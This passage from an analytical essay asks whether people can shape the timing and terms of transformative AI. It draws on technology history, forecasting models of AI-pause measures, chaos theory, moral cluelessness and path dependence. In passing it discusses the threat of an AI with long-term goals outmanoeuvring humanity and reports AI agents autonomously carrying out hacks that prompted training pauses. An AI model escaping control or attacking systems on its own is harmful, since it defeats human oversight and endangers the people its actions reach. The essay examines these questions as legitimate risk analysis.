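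Barnett and colleagues conclude that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. They recommend hastening it because they expect enormous benefits, including cures that could extend billions of lives. Drago thinks their recruiting shows that they don't really believe automation is inevitable, since people who believed that would have no need to help it along. He notes that Marx called the revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to start one. But the recruiting is consistent with their view, because they say that people can change the date, and they are hiring engineers to bring it forward. A better objection is that if they can bring the date forward, other people can push it back. Barnett and colleagues concede that delay and regulation may be possible.

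### Technologies that people declined

Human cloning is the obvious candidate for a technology that everyone could have had but nobody adopted. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and as far as anyone knows, nobody has cloned a person since. Barnett and colleagues call this an apparently genuine counterexample, but argue that a country that cloned its most talented people would wait many decades for any competitive benefit, so one human generation is too short a test. The arithmetic above supports them, since a small or distant advantage takes a very long time to produce convergence. For the same reason, cloning is no evidence for their view, because we would see the same restraint whether or not people can resist a technology with quick benefits.

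Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, listed many other cases in a 2022 essay about slowing AI down, and the group has since collected more of what it calls resisted technological temptations. One is vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills around half a million people a year. American regulators blocked trials of these vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s, and no other country produced one in the meantime. This shows that a single regulator can hold up something very valuable for decades without a treaty. But the vaccine would have helped patients, many of them in poor countries, and no government fell behind its rivals by going without it.

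Genetic engineering is a more mixed case. In 1974, leading biologists agreed to pause some experiments combining DNA from different organisms. They agreed on safety rules the following year at Asilomar in California, and the work resumed. Their efforts changed the conditions under which the technology was developed but only slightly affected when it arrived. Editing the genes of human embryos has met stronger resistance. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, and a court in China sent him to prison. Grace points out that countries have barely pursued this technology even though it might make them more competitive, and that they have held back without any explicit agreement. As with cloning, though, the benefit would come a generation later.

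Weapons are the hardest test of whether rivals can resist competitive pressure, because military advantage can come quickly and rivals have good reason to fear each other. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly built an enormous programme. Most other countries have not pursued these weapons. Grace acknowledges that this may be because the weapons aren't very useful, in which case those countries had little to give up.

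None of these cases has all the features needed to refute the narrow version of the thesis, but they do refute the broader version people often assert, that somebody will always build anything valuable. Social disapproval, cautious regulators and fear of accidents have often been enough to stop people from building something when its advantage was slow to arrive, shared or easy to get some other way.

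Advanced AI looks more like nuclear weapons than like cloning, since its benefits could come within months and go mainly to whoever has it. But a nuclear weapon is useful to its owner because the owner controls when it detonates. Nobody gains that kind of advantage from an AI system they can't control, which fits Garfinkel's point that almost everybody wants AI to do what its users intend. A developer may still build a system it can't control, because it can see the gains from slightly more capability immediately but may not notice the loss of control until later.

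### What competition leaves open

The evidence that people can't stop a technology from arriving is far stronger than the evidence that they can't change when it arrives, which technologies arrive before it, who controls it when it does, or on what terms.

The telephone would have come without Bell, but the timing of the two filings that day helped him get the patent. Nuclear weapons would probably have come without the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built them during the Second World War, but later and perhaps to a different country first. Government subsidies made solar panels cheap sooner. Drago argues that AI arrived decades early because of choices that made little commercial sense at the time, such as Google's decision to publish the transformer, the design behind today's language models. "Decades" is hard to believe if Merton was right about simultaneous discovery.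 A difference of a few years is plausible, and it could matter a good deal if it gave safety researchers more time or changed which country was ahead.

The terms on which automation happens may matter most. In a 2025 article that Drago quotes, Barnett guessed that human wages had about a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within a century. Mechanize answers that people could live on investments, government support or charity. How well they lived would then depend on who owned the machines and what the state did with the proceeds, and the argument from simultaneous invention doesn't settle either question. So even someone who accepts that automation is inevitable should think we still have a lot to decide.

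But competition could narrow these choices too. Dafoe's mechanism favours whatever makes a society stronger, which can include its institutions as well as its machines. For the last two centuries, countries that educated their people and kept them healthy also gained productive workers and capable soldiers. If machines do the work and the fighting, those benefits largely disappear. Drago points to states that live on oil revenue, most of which invest little in their people because they don't need them. A country that supports an unemployed population generously might then grow a little more slowly than one that doesn't. How much this matters depends on how fierce the competition is and how much the support costs. A very rich country could probably afford it for a long time, particularly if its rivals were doing the same.

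Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, accepts that AI will arrive but denies that its character is settled. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that stopping AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get there first. But he thinks the size of the risks depends heavily on how developers train their systems, what safeguards they add and whether they are willing to hold a model back, rather than being fixed like the odds of a dice roll.

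### A six-week delay and what it changed

The same essay described a small test of whether one company can change the timing. Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns from an enormous quantity of text. According to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and its security against theft. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that he also left open a longer delay if progress on safety and security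 was unsatisfactory by January.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about a twentieth of the delay's length (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thought the true figure was slightly higher.

The estimate comes from the group's model of how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. The result is so small mainly because Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research. Its staff can keep testing ideas with the models they already have, and the delayed run can use whatever they learn. They lose a few weeks' help from a somewhat better model.

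The same model gives much longer delays for other measures. One is a waiting period before a company may use a new AI model for its own AI research. Amodei proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's model themselves to estimate how long waiting periods would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The group has also proposed capping the computing power that companies use for research that makes AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would set the cap at 15% of a company's computing power. In their example, a company starts at 64%.

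| Measure | What it postpones | Modelled delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months | Lifland |
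| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Rapid, self-accelerating AI progress | About a year | Larsen and Dean |

A waiting period can delay progress by more than its own length because it applies again to each new model, so every round of research has a weaker assistant. Even so, Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait causes a delay of only about four months, since the latest model researchers may use is only slightly behind the newest one. The cap causes a longer delay because it limits the research itself. On these figures, a single company that pauses once can hardly change the date, which is roughly what Barnett and colleagues would expect. A rule that limited research at all the leading companies could change it by a year or so.

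These numbers are much less certain than they look. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the model in which AI improves more slowly at the kinds of research judgement that are hard to measure. That one change moved the date at which AI surpasses top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. When the date can shift by 20 months, it is hard to put much weight on a difference of two or three days. The comparison between measures is probably more reliable than any individual figure, but it also depends on the model being right about what holds research back.

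The figure of 2 to 3 days also leaves out how people outside Anthropic might respond. Amodei hopes that careful practices will spread, which he calls a race to the top. He says that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, those companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, and that this leads others to race too. A pause could equally help a less careful rival catch up.

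Companies show some signs of responding to one another on safety, but nothing yet links those signs to the delay. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published data on the company's pretraining progress. He proposed that companies adopt common limits on capability and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their systems well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Earlier in the year, Anthropic became the second of the leading companies to reveal that it had temporarily paused some advanced training, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Both companies had been worried about AI agents carrying out attacks on their own, so a shared problem explains the pauses at least as well as imitation does.

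Another omission is the effect that slowing American companies would have on China. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that it would slow Chinese companies too, because they would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. If so, a pause would give up less of the American lead than it seems to.

The largest effect this estimate omits may be the delay's influence on legislation. Amodei presented the delay as a first step towards rules that he wants Congress to pass. If it raised the chance of a cap like Larsen and Dean's by one percentage point, the expected delay from that alone would be 0.01 × 365, or 3.65 days, more than the direct effect. Nobody knows whether it raised the chance at all, and it could have lowered the chance if legislators decided that voluntary action was enough.

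Anthropic paused mainly to make its model better protected and better behaved, not to postpone dangerous AI, and it moved more than 100 staff to safety work, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. If that work succeeds, it will change the conditions under which the technology arrives but hardly change the date, so counting the days of delay would not measure its effect.

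But competition does limit how far a company can go alone. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew a pledge to hold back potentially dangerous AI, saying it would no longer do so if rivals were close to matching it, Dawn reported. The 1,386 employees of AI companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) say every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. They therefore ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing everyone together. They are trying to weaken the competition that Dafoe's mechanism depends on. Amodei and Lifland disagree about how wide an agreement would have to be. Amodei's proposals rely mostly on American law, though he also wants cooperation with China. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he expects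 China would have to agree to slow down too.

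## Chaos and tangled causes: large effects that cannot be aimed

Competition leaves parts of a transition open, but that only helps people who can tell which way their actions will affect it. Sometimes they can't, even when a small action has enormous effects. The clearest examples are chaotic systems, in which tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially, so that prediction fails beyond a certain time.

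### How a small error grows

Even a rule for turning one number into another can be chaotic. One such rule replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), then does the same to the result, and so on. Starting from 0.3, it gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then 0.9943. The rule involves no randomness. But suppose the starting number is really 0.300001 and somebody measures it as 0.3.

| Steps | Forecast, starting from 0.3 | Reality, starting from 0.300001 |
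|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.0430 |
| 15 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| 20 | 0.942 | 0.033 |

The forecast is very accurate after ten steps but useless after twenty. If we write x as sin²θ, the rule gives 4 sin²θ cos²θ, which equals sin²(2θ), so each step doubles the angle and any error in it. The error in x grows faster at some steps than at others, but on average it also doubles. Twenty doublings multiply an error by about a million, so an error of one millionth grows as large as the whole range of possible values.

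Better measurement helps only a little. Measuring the starting number a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about ten steps, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. In pinball, according to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so even a measurement accurate to one part in a million would be useless within nine bounces. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) puts the limit for weather forecasts at about ten days.

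A nudge grows in the same way as an error. Suppose the starting number is 0.3 and someone adds a millionth. This changes the twentieth value from 0.942 to 0.033. But if they knew the starting number only to the nearest thousandth, they could not tell whether the nudge would raise or lower the twentieth value. To choose the direction, they would have needed to know the starting number to within about a millionth. In the formula for leverage in section 2, d (how much an action changes the odds) may be large here, but q (the chance of pushing the right way) is one half, so the expected gain is zero.

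### Two ways to influence a chaotic system

People can still influence a chaotic system by changing the rule it follows. Under the rule above, nobody can predict the thousandth value, but from almost any starting number, about a fifth of the values in the long run are below 0.1. If the 4 in the rule becomes 3.83, almost every starting number eventually leads to the same repeating cycle of three values, roughly 0.156, 0.505 and 0.957. Someone who wanted to avoid values below 0.1 in the long run could make this change without knowing the current value.

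The climate works somewhat like this. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day in 2060, but scientists are confident that more carbon dioxide in the air will make that decade warmer. The weather stays chaotic, so a closer comparison is lowering the logistic map's parameter from 4 to 3.9. The value keeps jumping about, but it soon stops falling below 0.095.

Laws, property rights and treaties may affect political events the way greenhouse gases affect weather. If so, a person could influence the long run by changing them, without being able to foresee a single election or war. But climate scientists know the physics of carbon dioxide, and nobody has equations for a society. Even with equations, a small change to them can have surprising results. In the logistic map, for example, the values repeat in a cycle when the parameter is 3.83 but are chaotic when it is 3.82.

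The other way is to make small corrections again and again. In 1990, the physicists Edward Ott and Celso Grebogi and the mathematician James Yorke showed how to do this in *Controlling Chaos*. In the example above, the value 0.75 leads back to itself, but any deviation from it doubles at each step, so the sequence never stays there. Their method is to wait until the value comes close to 0.75 and then adjust the rule slightly. If the value is 0.751, the ordinary rule sends it to about 0.748. Raising the 4 to 4.0107 for one step sends it to within a few millionths of 0.75 instead. After that, tiny adjustments are enough to hold it there. But someone has to keep measuring and adjusting, because once the adjustments stop, the remaining error will spread over the whole range in fewer than twenty steps.

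NASA used this kind of sensitivity to redirect ISEE-3, a spacecraft it had launched in 1978 to study the solar wind. The combined gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun makes some paths through space extremely sensitive to small changes in speed. From 1982, controllers used a series of small engine burns and five passes by the Moon to send the craft to a comet. In 1985 it became the first spacecraft to visit one. A little fuel was enough only because engineers kept tracking the craft and working out the next burn. They could not have done it with one push at launch. AI Impacts makes the same point about controlling the weather, which would require adjusting the inputs every day as new uncertainties grew.

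So a system's sensitivity can let people influence it with little effort if they can observe it closely and act often. It helps much less if they want to act once, early, and correctly predict the result decades later.

### Do societies behave this way?

Historians can't rerun the past with one detail changed, but experimenters have done something similar on a small scale. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (*Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, 2006) set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. A fifth of them saw only the names of the bands and songs. The experimenters divided the rest at random among eight separate "worlds", where they could also see how often earlier visitors to their world had downloaded each song. Every song started with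 no downloads everywhere, so any difference between the worlds came from chance and from people influencing each other.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with roughly 700 people in each world. The songs appeared in random order in the first run. In the second, the most downloaded songs appeared at the top, which made other people's choices harder to ignore. For each song, they measured how unpredictable success was by taking the difference in its share of downloads between two worlds, averaged over every pair of worlds. Luck would produce some difference even if everyone chose alone, so they also split the people who saw no download counts into random halves, a thousand times over, and compared those. In both runs the worlds differed from each other more than the halves did, and the difference between worlds was larger in the second run.

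Quality still mattered. Songs that were popular among people choosing alone rarely did badly anywhere, and the least popular rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Similarly, in the competition described in section 3, a technology with an overwhelming advantage may spread whatever happens, but the outcome among technologies that are about equally good depends on luck.

Although it was hard to predict which songs would succeed, the people running the website could still influence the outcome. Salganik and Watts's follow-up, *Leading the Herd Astray*, reports an experiment in which 12,207 people saw false download counts that reversed the songs' real popularity. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. So a social process can be hard for its participants to predict and still fairly easy to steer for someone who controls what they see.

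Choosing a free song is much less serious than choosing a government. *Hit or Miss?* (2009), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, studies governments using the 251 attempts to assassinate national leaders between 1875 and 2004 in which the attacker actually used a weapon. The leader died in 59 of them. Whether a bullet or bomb kills its target is largely a matter of luck, so countries whose leader narrowly survived are a reasonable comparison for countries whose leader died. In 1939, for example, Hitler left a Munich beer hall 13 minutes before a bomb went off near where he had been speaking.

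When assassins targeted an autocrat, the country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy if the attempt succeeded than if it failed. The difference was still visible ten years later. Jones and Olken found no such effect for democratic leaders, probably because democracies already have rules for replacing them.

This is good evidence that small accidents can change a country for at least a decade. It also shows that such effects can have a predictable direction on average, which is more than the mathematics of chaos would suggest. But the people who planned the attacks had little control over what followed. About three-quarters of the attempts failed, and weaker evidence suggests that a failed attempt made democracy slightly less likely. Even when an attempt succeeded, a 13-point difference means that the leader's death probably made no difference to democracy in many countries.

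The two studies show that some outcomes are very sensitive to luck while others hardly are, and that institutions affect which outcomes are sensitive. Neither study shows that societies are chaotic in the mathematical sense, since neither measured how fast small differences grow.

### What chaos does to long-range plans

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman think this sensitivity limits the value of planning far ahead, however clever the planner. Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, were arguing against the fear that an AI with long-term goals would outmanoeuvre humanity. They accept that such an AI may exist and may reason far better than people do. But they argue that better reasoning becomes less useful as the planner looks further ahead. Skill makes a large difference to forecasts over a middling distance. Beyond that, a complicated model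 of the weather or the economy does no better than a simple rule of thumb, and a person can use the rule of thumb as well as a machine can. They therefore expect that people who have help from AI systems built for short tasks could hold their own against an AI with a long-term strategy. (They add in a footnote that they don't mean chaos in the full formal sense.)

As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite the scores of Swedish men on the army's cognitive tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above the average, and economists about 1. The chief executives of the largest companies scored only 0.85 above, members of parliament 0.7 and mayors 0.6. If long-range decisions rewarded raw reasoning ability, Barak and Edelman would expect the people who make those decisions to come from the very top of the distribution.

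AI Impacts offers another explanation for the Swedish figures. Leaders also need qualities such as charisma, and if selecting for those means accepting somewhat lower test scores, we would see the same pattern even if reasoning were very useful to a chief executive. Good rules of thumb can also be hard to find. The argument shows that a more intelligent planner's advantage shrinks as it plans further ahead, but not that it shrinks to nearly nothing. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that if chaos made long-term planning useless, humans' long-term plans would fail too, yet some succeed.

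I think the replies are right about AI, but they don't fully restore the value of an early plan. A planner facing chaos can gather money, knowledge or allies that would be useful in many futures, or adjust the plan as events unfold. A very intelligent AI could do both better than people can, but it can't calculate a single move that will produce a chosen result after a long chain of unpredictable events. AI Impacts mentions that a good pinball player would aim to avoid the most chaotic parts of the board. It seems sensible for anyone hoping to influence a transition to do the same and look for effects that don't depend on a long series of chance events.

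### Simple and complex cluelessness

Moral philosophers call their version of this problem cluelessness, meaning an inability to judge whether the unforeseen consequences of one action are better or worse than those of another. Hilary Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This slightly delays them both, which delays other people, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A delay of a few seconds is enough to change which child they conceive. Everything that child and its descendants do is then partly a consequence of helping the old lady.

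In *Cluelessness*, Greaves argues that we can't dismiss these consequences by assuming that they fade or cancel out. They don't fade, because the number of people affected grows with each generation. The next section discusses whether the *foreseeable* effects of an action fade. The good and bad consequences probably don't cancel out either. Suppose an action has 10,000 independent consequences, each equally likely to be worth plus one or minus one. The total will on average be about 80 units from zero, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of consequences.

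But before acting, we have no reason to expect the total to be positive rather than negative. Helping the old lady could lead to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but not helping her is equally likely to do so. Because the probabilities match, these consequences don't affect the difference in expected value between the two actions. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks we can ignore it.

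The philosopher James Lenman objects that having no evidence either way doesn't entitle anyone to assign equal probabilities. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, you might treat "red" and "not red" as equally likely, or you might treat red, blue, yellow and every other colour as equally likely, which gives red a much lower probability. Greaves accepts that the general principle leads to contradictions like this, but thinks it can safely be applied to the stories about the old lady because each has an exact counterpart. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* disagrees, and argues that cluelessness is a more serious problem than Greaves believes.

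In cases of complex cluelessness, by contrast, we have some reasons to think that one action's unforeseen consequences will tend to be substantially better than another's, other reasons to think they will tend to be substantially worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons against each other. Greaves's example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out bed nets. The nets save children's lives, which may change the size of the population for generations. There are serious arguments on both sides about whether a larger population would be good or bad. Because these arguments don't mirror each other, we can't simply assume that better and worse outcomes are equally likely.

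### Sensitive and insensitive causes

Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, distinguishes sensitive from insensitive causal links to explain why simple cluelessness is harmless and complex cluelessness isn't. A link is sensitive if small changes in circumstances would break it, and insensitive otherwise. The distinction comes from the philosophers David Lewis and James Woodward. Pressing a switch causes a lamp to light whatever the weather and whoever is in the room, so that link is fairly insensitive. The link between smoking and lung cancer is too, since it holds for people with many different genes and histories. Helping the old lady may have caused a man named Max to exist, but that link is sensitive because it depended on where countless other drivers and pedestrians happened to be that day.

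Friederich argues that we can ignore sensitive effects. Max's existence depended on a vast number of other details as much as on someone helping the old lady, so it is arbitrary to call her helper the cause. If people were responsible for all such effects, everybody would be responsible for practically everything. A simpler reason to ignore these effects is that a person with ordinary knowledge can't tell which way they will go. Friederich notes an exception in physics, where experimenters hold conditions so steady that they can use sensitive causes. The controllers of ISEE-3 did something similar by measuring well and correcting the spacecraft's course often.

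Complex cluelessness usually involves insensitive causes, because we have reason to expect a kind of consequence only if something produces it fairly regularly. A couple wondering whether children would make them happy know that children often give parents a sense of purpose and often bring money worries. Both effects occur across many kinds of families, so the couple can foresee each of them, but they may still have no idea which will matter more.

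(The match isn't perfect. Friederich imagines a traveller who reaches a fork on the way to a harbour and has no clue which road leads there. Whether she catches her boat depends quite insensitively on which road she takes, but her cluelessness is simple.)

This gives Friederich a reply to Greaves about bed nets, in which he separates three worries. The first is that saving lives in poor countries will lead to ecological collapse. Decades of evidence count against this, since life expectancy has risen and the predicted catastrophes haven't happened. The second is that giving out nets does some regular local harm, which researchers can look for. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, considered whether the nets made mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, damaged local markets, led to unequal treatment or drew skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. It judged that none of these was likely to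 outweigh the benefit. The third worry is that one particular child may grow up to be a brutal military leader. This is a sensitive effect, so we can set it aside.

Greaves has suggested a different response, which is to concentrate on actions meant to improve the very long run, such as reducing the risk of human extinction. If the distant consequences of an action matter most anyway, it makes sense to choose actions for those consequences. Friederich doubts that this avoids the problem. He can't think of anything a medieval peasant could have done to systematically improve the lives of people many hundreds of years later, much as Garfinkel couldn't think of a plan for his Englishman. He allows that the present may be special, either because the risk of extinction is unusually high or because AI may soon fix society's values for a very long time. But even then, he argues, people can only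 affect the far future by acting on something today and relying on a chain of insensitive causes to carry the effect forward. The links in that chain are also connected to other things, and those connections may be just as robust as the chain. The result depends on how they all combine, which is very difficult to predict.

### The example of solar geoengineering

Friederich's main example is research into solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. He sets out how the research is supposed to help:

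1. Scientists learn whether the method is feasible.
2. They tell policymakers that it is an option.
3. Governments draw up plans to use it.
4. They spray fine particles into the upper atmosphere.
5. The particles reflect some sunlight.
6. The air is cooler than it would otherwise have been.

Each step could happen in many circumstances, so the chain is fairly insensitive to them. But another path branches off at step 2. Once policymakers believe they could cool the planet later, they may try less hard to cut emissions now, which leads to more warming. This effect doesn't depend on unusual circumstances either, since people often take less care when they think there is a remedy. A further path starts at step 4. The particles would change rainfall as well as temperature, and some places could lose rain they need.

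The side effect on emissions could come decades before the benefit, and it could come even if no government ever reaches step 4. Researchers also can't easily find out how large it is. GiveWell could study the record of a charity that had already given out many nets, but geoengineering has no comparable record, and Friederich thinks even a small trial might weaken the will to cut emissions.

He gives other, similar examples. Cutting nuclear arsenals could make war more likely if it left a country less able to retaliate and so made a first strike more tempting. Research that makes viruses more dangerous to prepare for pandemics could start one through a laboratory accident. A careful AI company that tries to stay ahead of careless rivals might bring on advanced AI before anyone knows how to make it safe. Mowshowitz's complaint about Anthropic in section 3 is similar. Even publicising a risk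 may give hostile people ideas.

### Do such plans tend to backfire?

Friederich concludes that serious attempts to shape the far future are "prone to backfiring". If he means that they could easily backfire, he has made a good case. But if he means that they will probably do more harm than good, that doesn't follow from the difficulty of telling whether the harmful path is stronger than the helpful one.

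Side effects are a reason to expect a plan to do harm overall only if there is some reason to think they will tend to be bad. Suppose a plan has one well-understood benefit worth one unit and several independent side effects, each equally likely to be worth plus one or minus one. With two side effects, the plan does more good than harm 75% of the time. With ten, it does so about 62% of the time, and with a hundred, about 54%. The side effects make the plan riskier, but its chance of doing more good than harm stays above one half and its average value is still one unit.

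One possible reason is that people who propose a plan have usually studied the benefit they want more carefully than the side effects, and they tend to pick the plan that looks best, which is often one they have overrated. This is a good reason to lower the estimate of any ambitious plan, although the lower estimate may still be positive. Another is that most random changes to a working machine make it worse. If peace between nuclear powers depends on a delicate arrangement that currently works, careless interference is more likely to damage it than improve it. I think this is the best argument for the stronger conclusion, but Friederich doesn't make it, and it is much weaker where the present course is dangerous.

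Friederich's examples don't establish a tendency either. They are plans that could go wrong in a way somebody has already described. To find out how often such plans go wrong, we would need a list that included the successes. One example may not even be a case of backfiring. Friederich warns that subsidies for wind and solar power alone may cut emissions considerably in the short term but make it very costly to eliminate emissions altogether. Such subsidies may be worse than a better-designed policy, but they could still be much better than doing nothing.

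People can also plan around an insensitive side effect, because it happens in a regular way. Governments that want smaller arsenals without making a first strike tempting can give up the missiles that are easiest to destroy and keep the submarines. Friederich says actions with no such complications are surprisingly hard to find. I suggest tracking asteroids and improving ventilation in public buildings, which should slow the spread of any airborne disease. Both work through a short chain of causes with few branches.

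A plan that will probably backfire can still be worth trying. Suppose, purely for illustration, that geoengineering research is certain to weaken efforts to cut emissions, adding 0.1°C of warming, but also has a one in five chance of leading to a programme that cools the world by 1°C. Four times out of five, the research makes the world 0.1°C warmer. On average, though, it makes the world 0.1°C cooler (0.2 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.1), so someone could expect it to backfire and still support it. If the research instead added 0.3°C of warming, it would make the world 0.1°C warmer on average. Nobody knows which figure is nearer the truth, and this is what makes the cluelessness complex.

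Greaves considers the possibility that in such cases a reasonable person should keep every set of probabilities the evidence allows, rather than settle on one. If the research is worth doing under some of these sets but not under others, then on one of the rules she discusses, it is permissible either to do it or not, and foresight gives no reason to prefer either option.

Gregory Lewis thinks this is giving up too soon. He argues in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* that these cases are distinctive because our best guesses are fragile, meaning that further study could easily change them. He concludes that we should make a guess and then put more work into the questions it depends on. To show that rough guesses are worth something, he cites his own record on a forecasting site, where he predicted elections, legislation and political resignations, often while knowing very little about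 them. On the scale used in section 2, where always answering 50% scores 0.25 and lower is better, he scored about 0.12, compared with about 0.16 for the typical forecaster on the same questions.

This is a fair point against despair, but those forecasters had an easier task than anyone trying to shape the distant future. They predicted what would happen, mostly within a year or so, and not what difference an action would make. They also learned from their mistakes because they found out whether they had been right, and nobody has had that feedback about effects centuries ahead.

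Controlling a chaotic system also depends on feedback. The engineers steering ISEE-3 could measure the result of one burn before deciding on the next, but someone trying now to improve the world that follows a transition may wait decades for the first sign of whether they are helping. They need something they can measure sooner that is reliably connected to the result they care about. AI safety researchers partly have this, because they can test whether a new method makes today's models easier to control. But they can't yet test whether it will work on much more capable models, or whether it will lead companies to release those models sooner.

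## Whether an early action settles the outcome and how long its effect lasts

Some processes are unpredictable without being chaotic. Nobody can foresee how they will end, but anyone who acts early knows which way the action pushes. These processes are path dependent, meaning that the outcome depends on earlier events that could easily have gone differently. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, the economist W. Brian Arthur showed that when technologies compete for users, small events don't always average out and can determine how the market ends up divided. His website, *W. Brian Arthur*, gives the example of a technology with a network of users. If it gets ahead, its network grows, which makes it more attractive and puts it further ahead.

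### Three urns

Mathematicians study path dependence with an urn of coloured balls, which might start with one red ball and one white one. Somebody draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another ball according to a fixed rule. A draw can stand for a customer choosing a product or a country choosing a kind of institution.

In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) describes a balancing process, in which each draw from an urn of red and white balls adds a ball of the other colour. If the urn is 60% red, most draws are red, so most new balls are white and the share of red falls. In the long run that share goes to one half, whatever anyone does early. Adding an extra red ball at the start raises the expected share of red by only about 0.0001 by the time the urn holds 100 balls.

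Now suppose each draw adds another ball of the colour drawn. If R of the N balls are red, the next draw is red with probability R/N, so the expected number of red balls afterwards is R + R/N. Dividing by the new total, N + 1, gives R/N again, so the expected final share always equals the present share. But the actual share can change a lot before it settles, and *History Matters* explains that at the start every final proportion is equally likely.

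In four draws, for example, the chance of drawing three reds and then a white is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5, or 1/20. The other three orders of three reds and a white each have the same chance, so this mixture comes up one time in five. So does each of the other four possible mixtures.

An extra red ball at the start raises the share of red from 1/2 to 2/3, so it raises the expected final share by 0.167. Once the urn holds 50 red and 50 white balls, an extra red one raises it by only 0.005. The final share is also much less uncertain by then, with its standard deviation down from 0.29 to 0.05. Someone who acts early therefore has more than thirty times as much influence, but is far less sure of getting the result they want. Even with the extra ball at the start, red ends up in the minority one time in four.

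Finally, the leading colour may gain more than its share. For example, the chance that the next ball is red might depend on the square of the number of red balls, so that a colour with 60% of the urn has a 69% chance of getting the next ball. Ermoliev, Arthur and Kaniovski (1987), in *Path-dependent processes and the emergence of macro-structure*, studied a wide class of urns like this, where the chance of adding a colour is a non-linear function of its share. Under the squared rule, one colour is certain to take over almost the whole urn, and after some point the other never gains another ball. But at the start it could be either colour. (According to *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025), three groups discovered the general model independently, so the mathematics of path dependence would probably have arrived without any one of them.)

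The table shows what one extra red ball does under each rule. Without it, red and white have equal chances.

| Rule | How the urn ends up | Chance red ends up ahead, with an extra red ball at the start | Chance red ends up ahead, with an extra red ball at 50 of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the other colour | Half red, half white | Neither ends up ahead | Neither ends up ahead |
| Add the same colour | Any mixture | 75% | 54% |
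| The leader gains more than its share | Almost all one colour | 88% | 57% |

So a forecaster can be certain that one colour will take over without knowing which. A transition like this is predictable, but early action can still influence how it turns out. AI may be an example, if we can be confident that a few systems will end up doing most of the world's work but not about who will control them.

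### What success breeding success does not show

An outcome can be fixed from the start even when success breeds success. Page shows this with an urn in which both colours benefit from being drawn, but one benefits much more. Each maroon draw adds one ball of each colour, which makes maroon more likely next time. Each brown draw adds a number of brown balls that grows as the process goes on. Sooner or later a brown ball is drawn, and brown then takes over completely. Barnett and colleagues claim that AI that replaces workers will outcompete AI that assists them. This could be true in the same way, since both kinds may improve with use and the first may still win from any starting point.

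Page also distinguishes an influence on what happens next from an influence on the final outcome. The gold strike near Sutter's Mill affected which parts of the American West filled up first, but people would probably have moved from Ohio to California eventually without it. Someone who studied only the years around 1850 would see that history had a large effect, and could easily overestimate how long that effect lasted.

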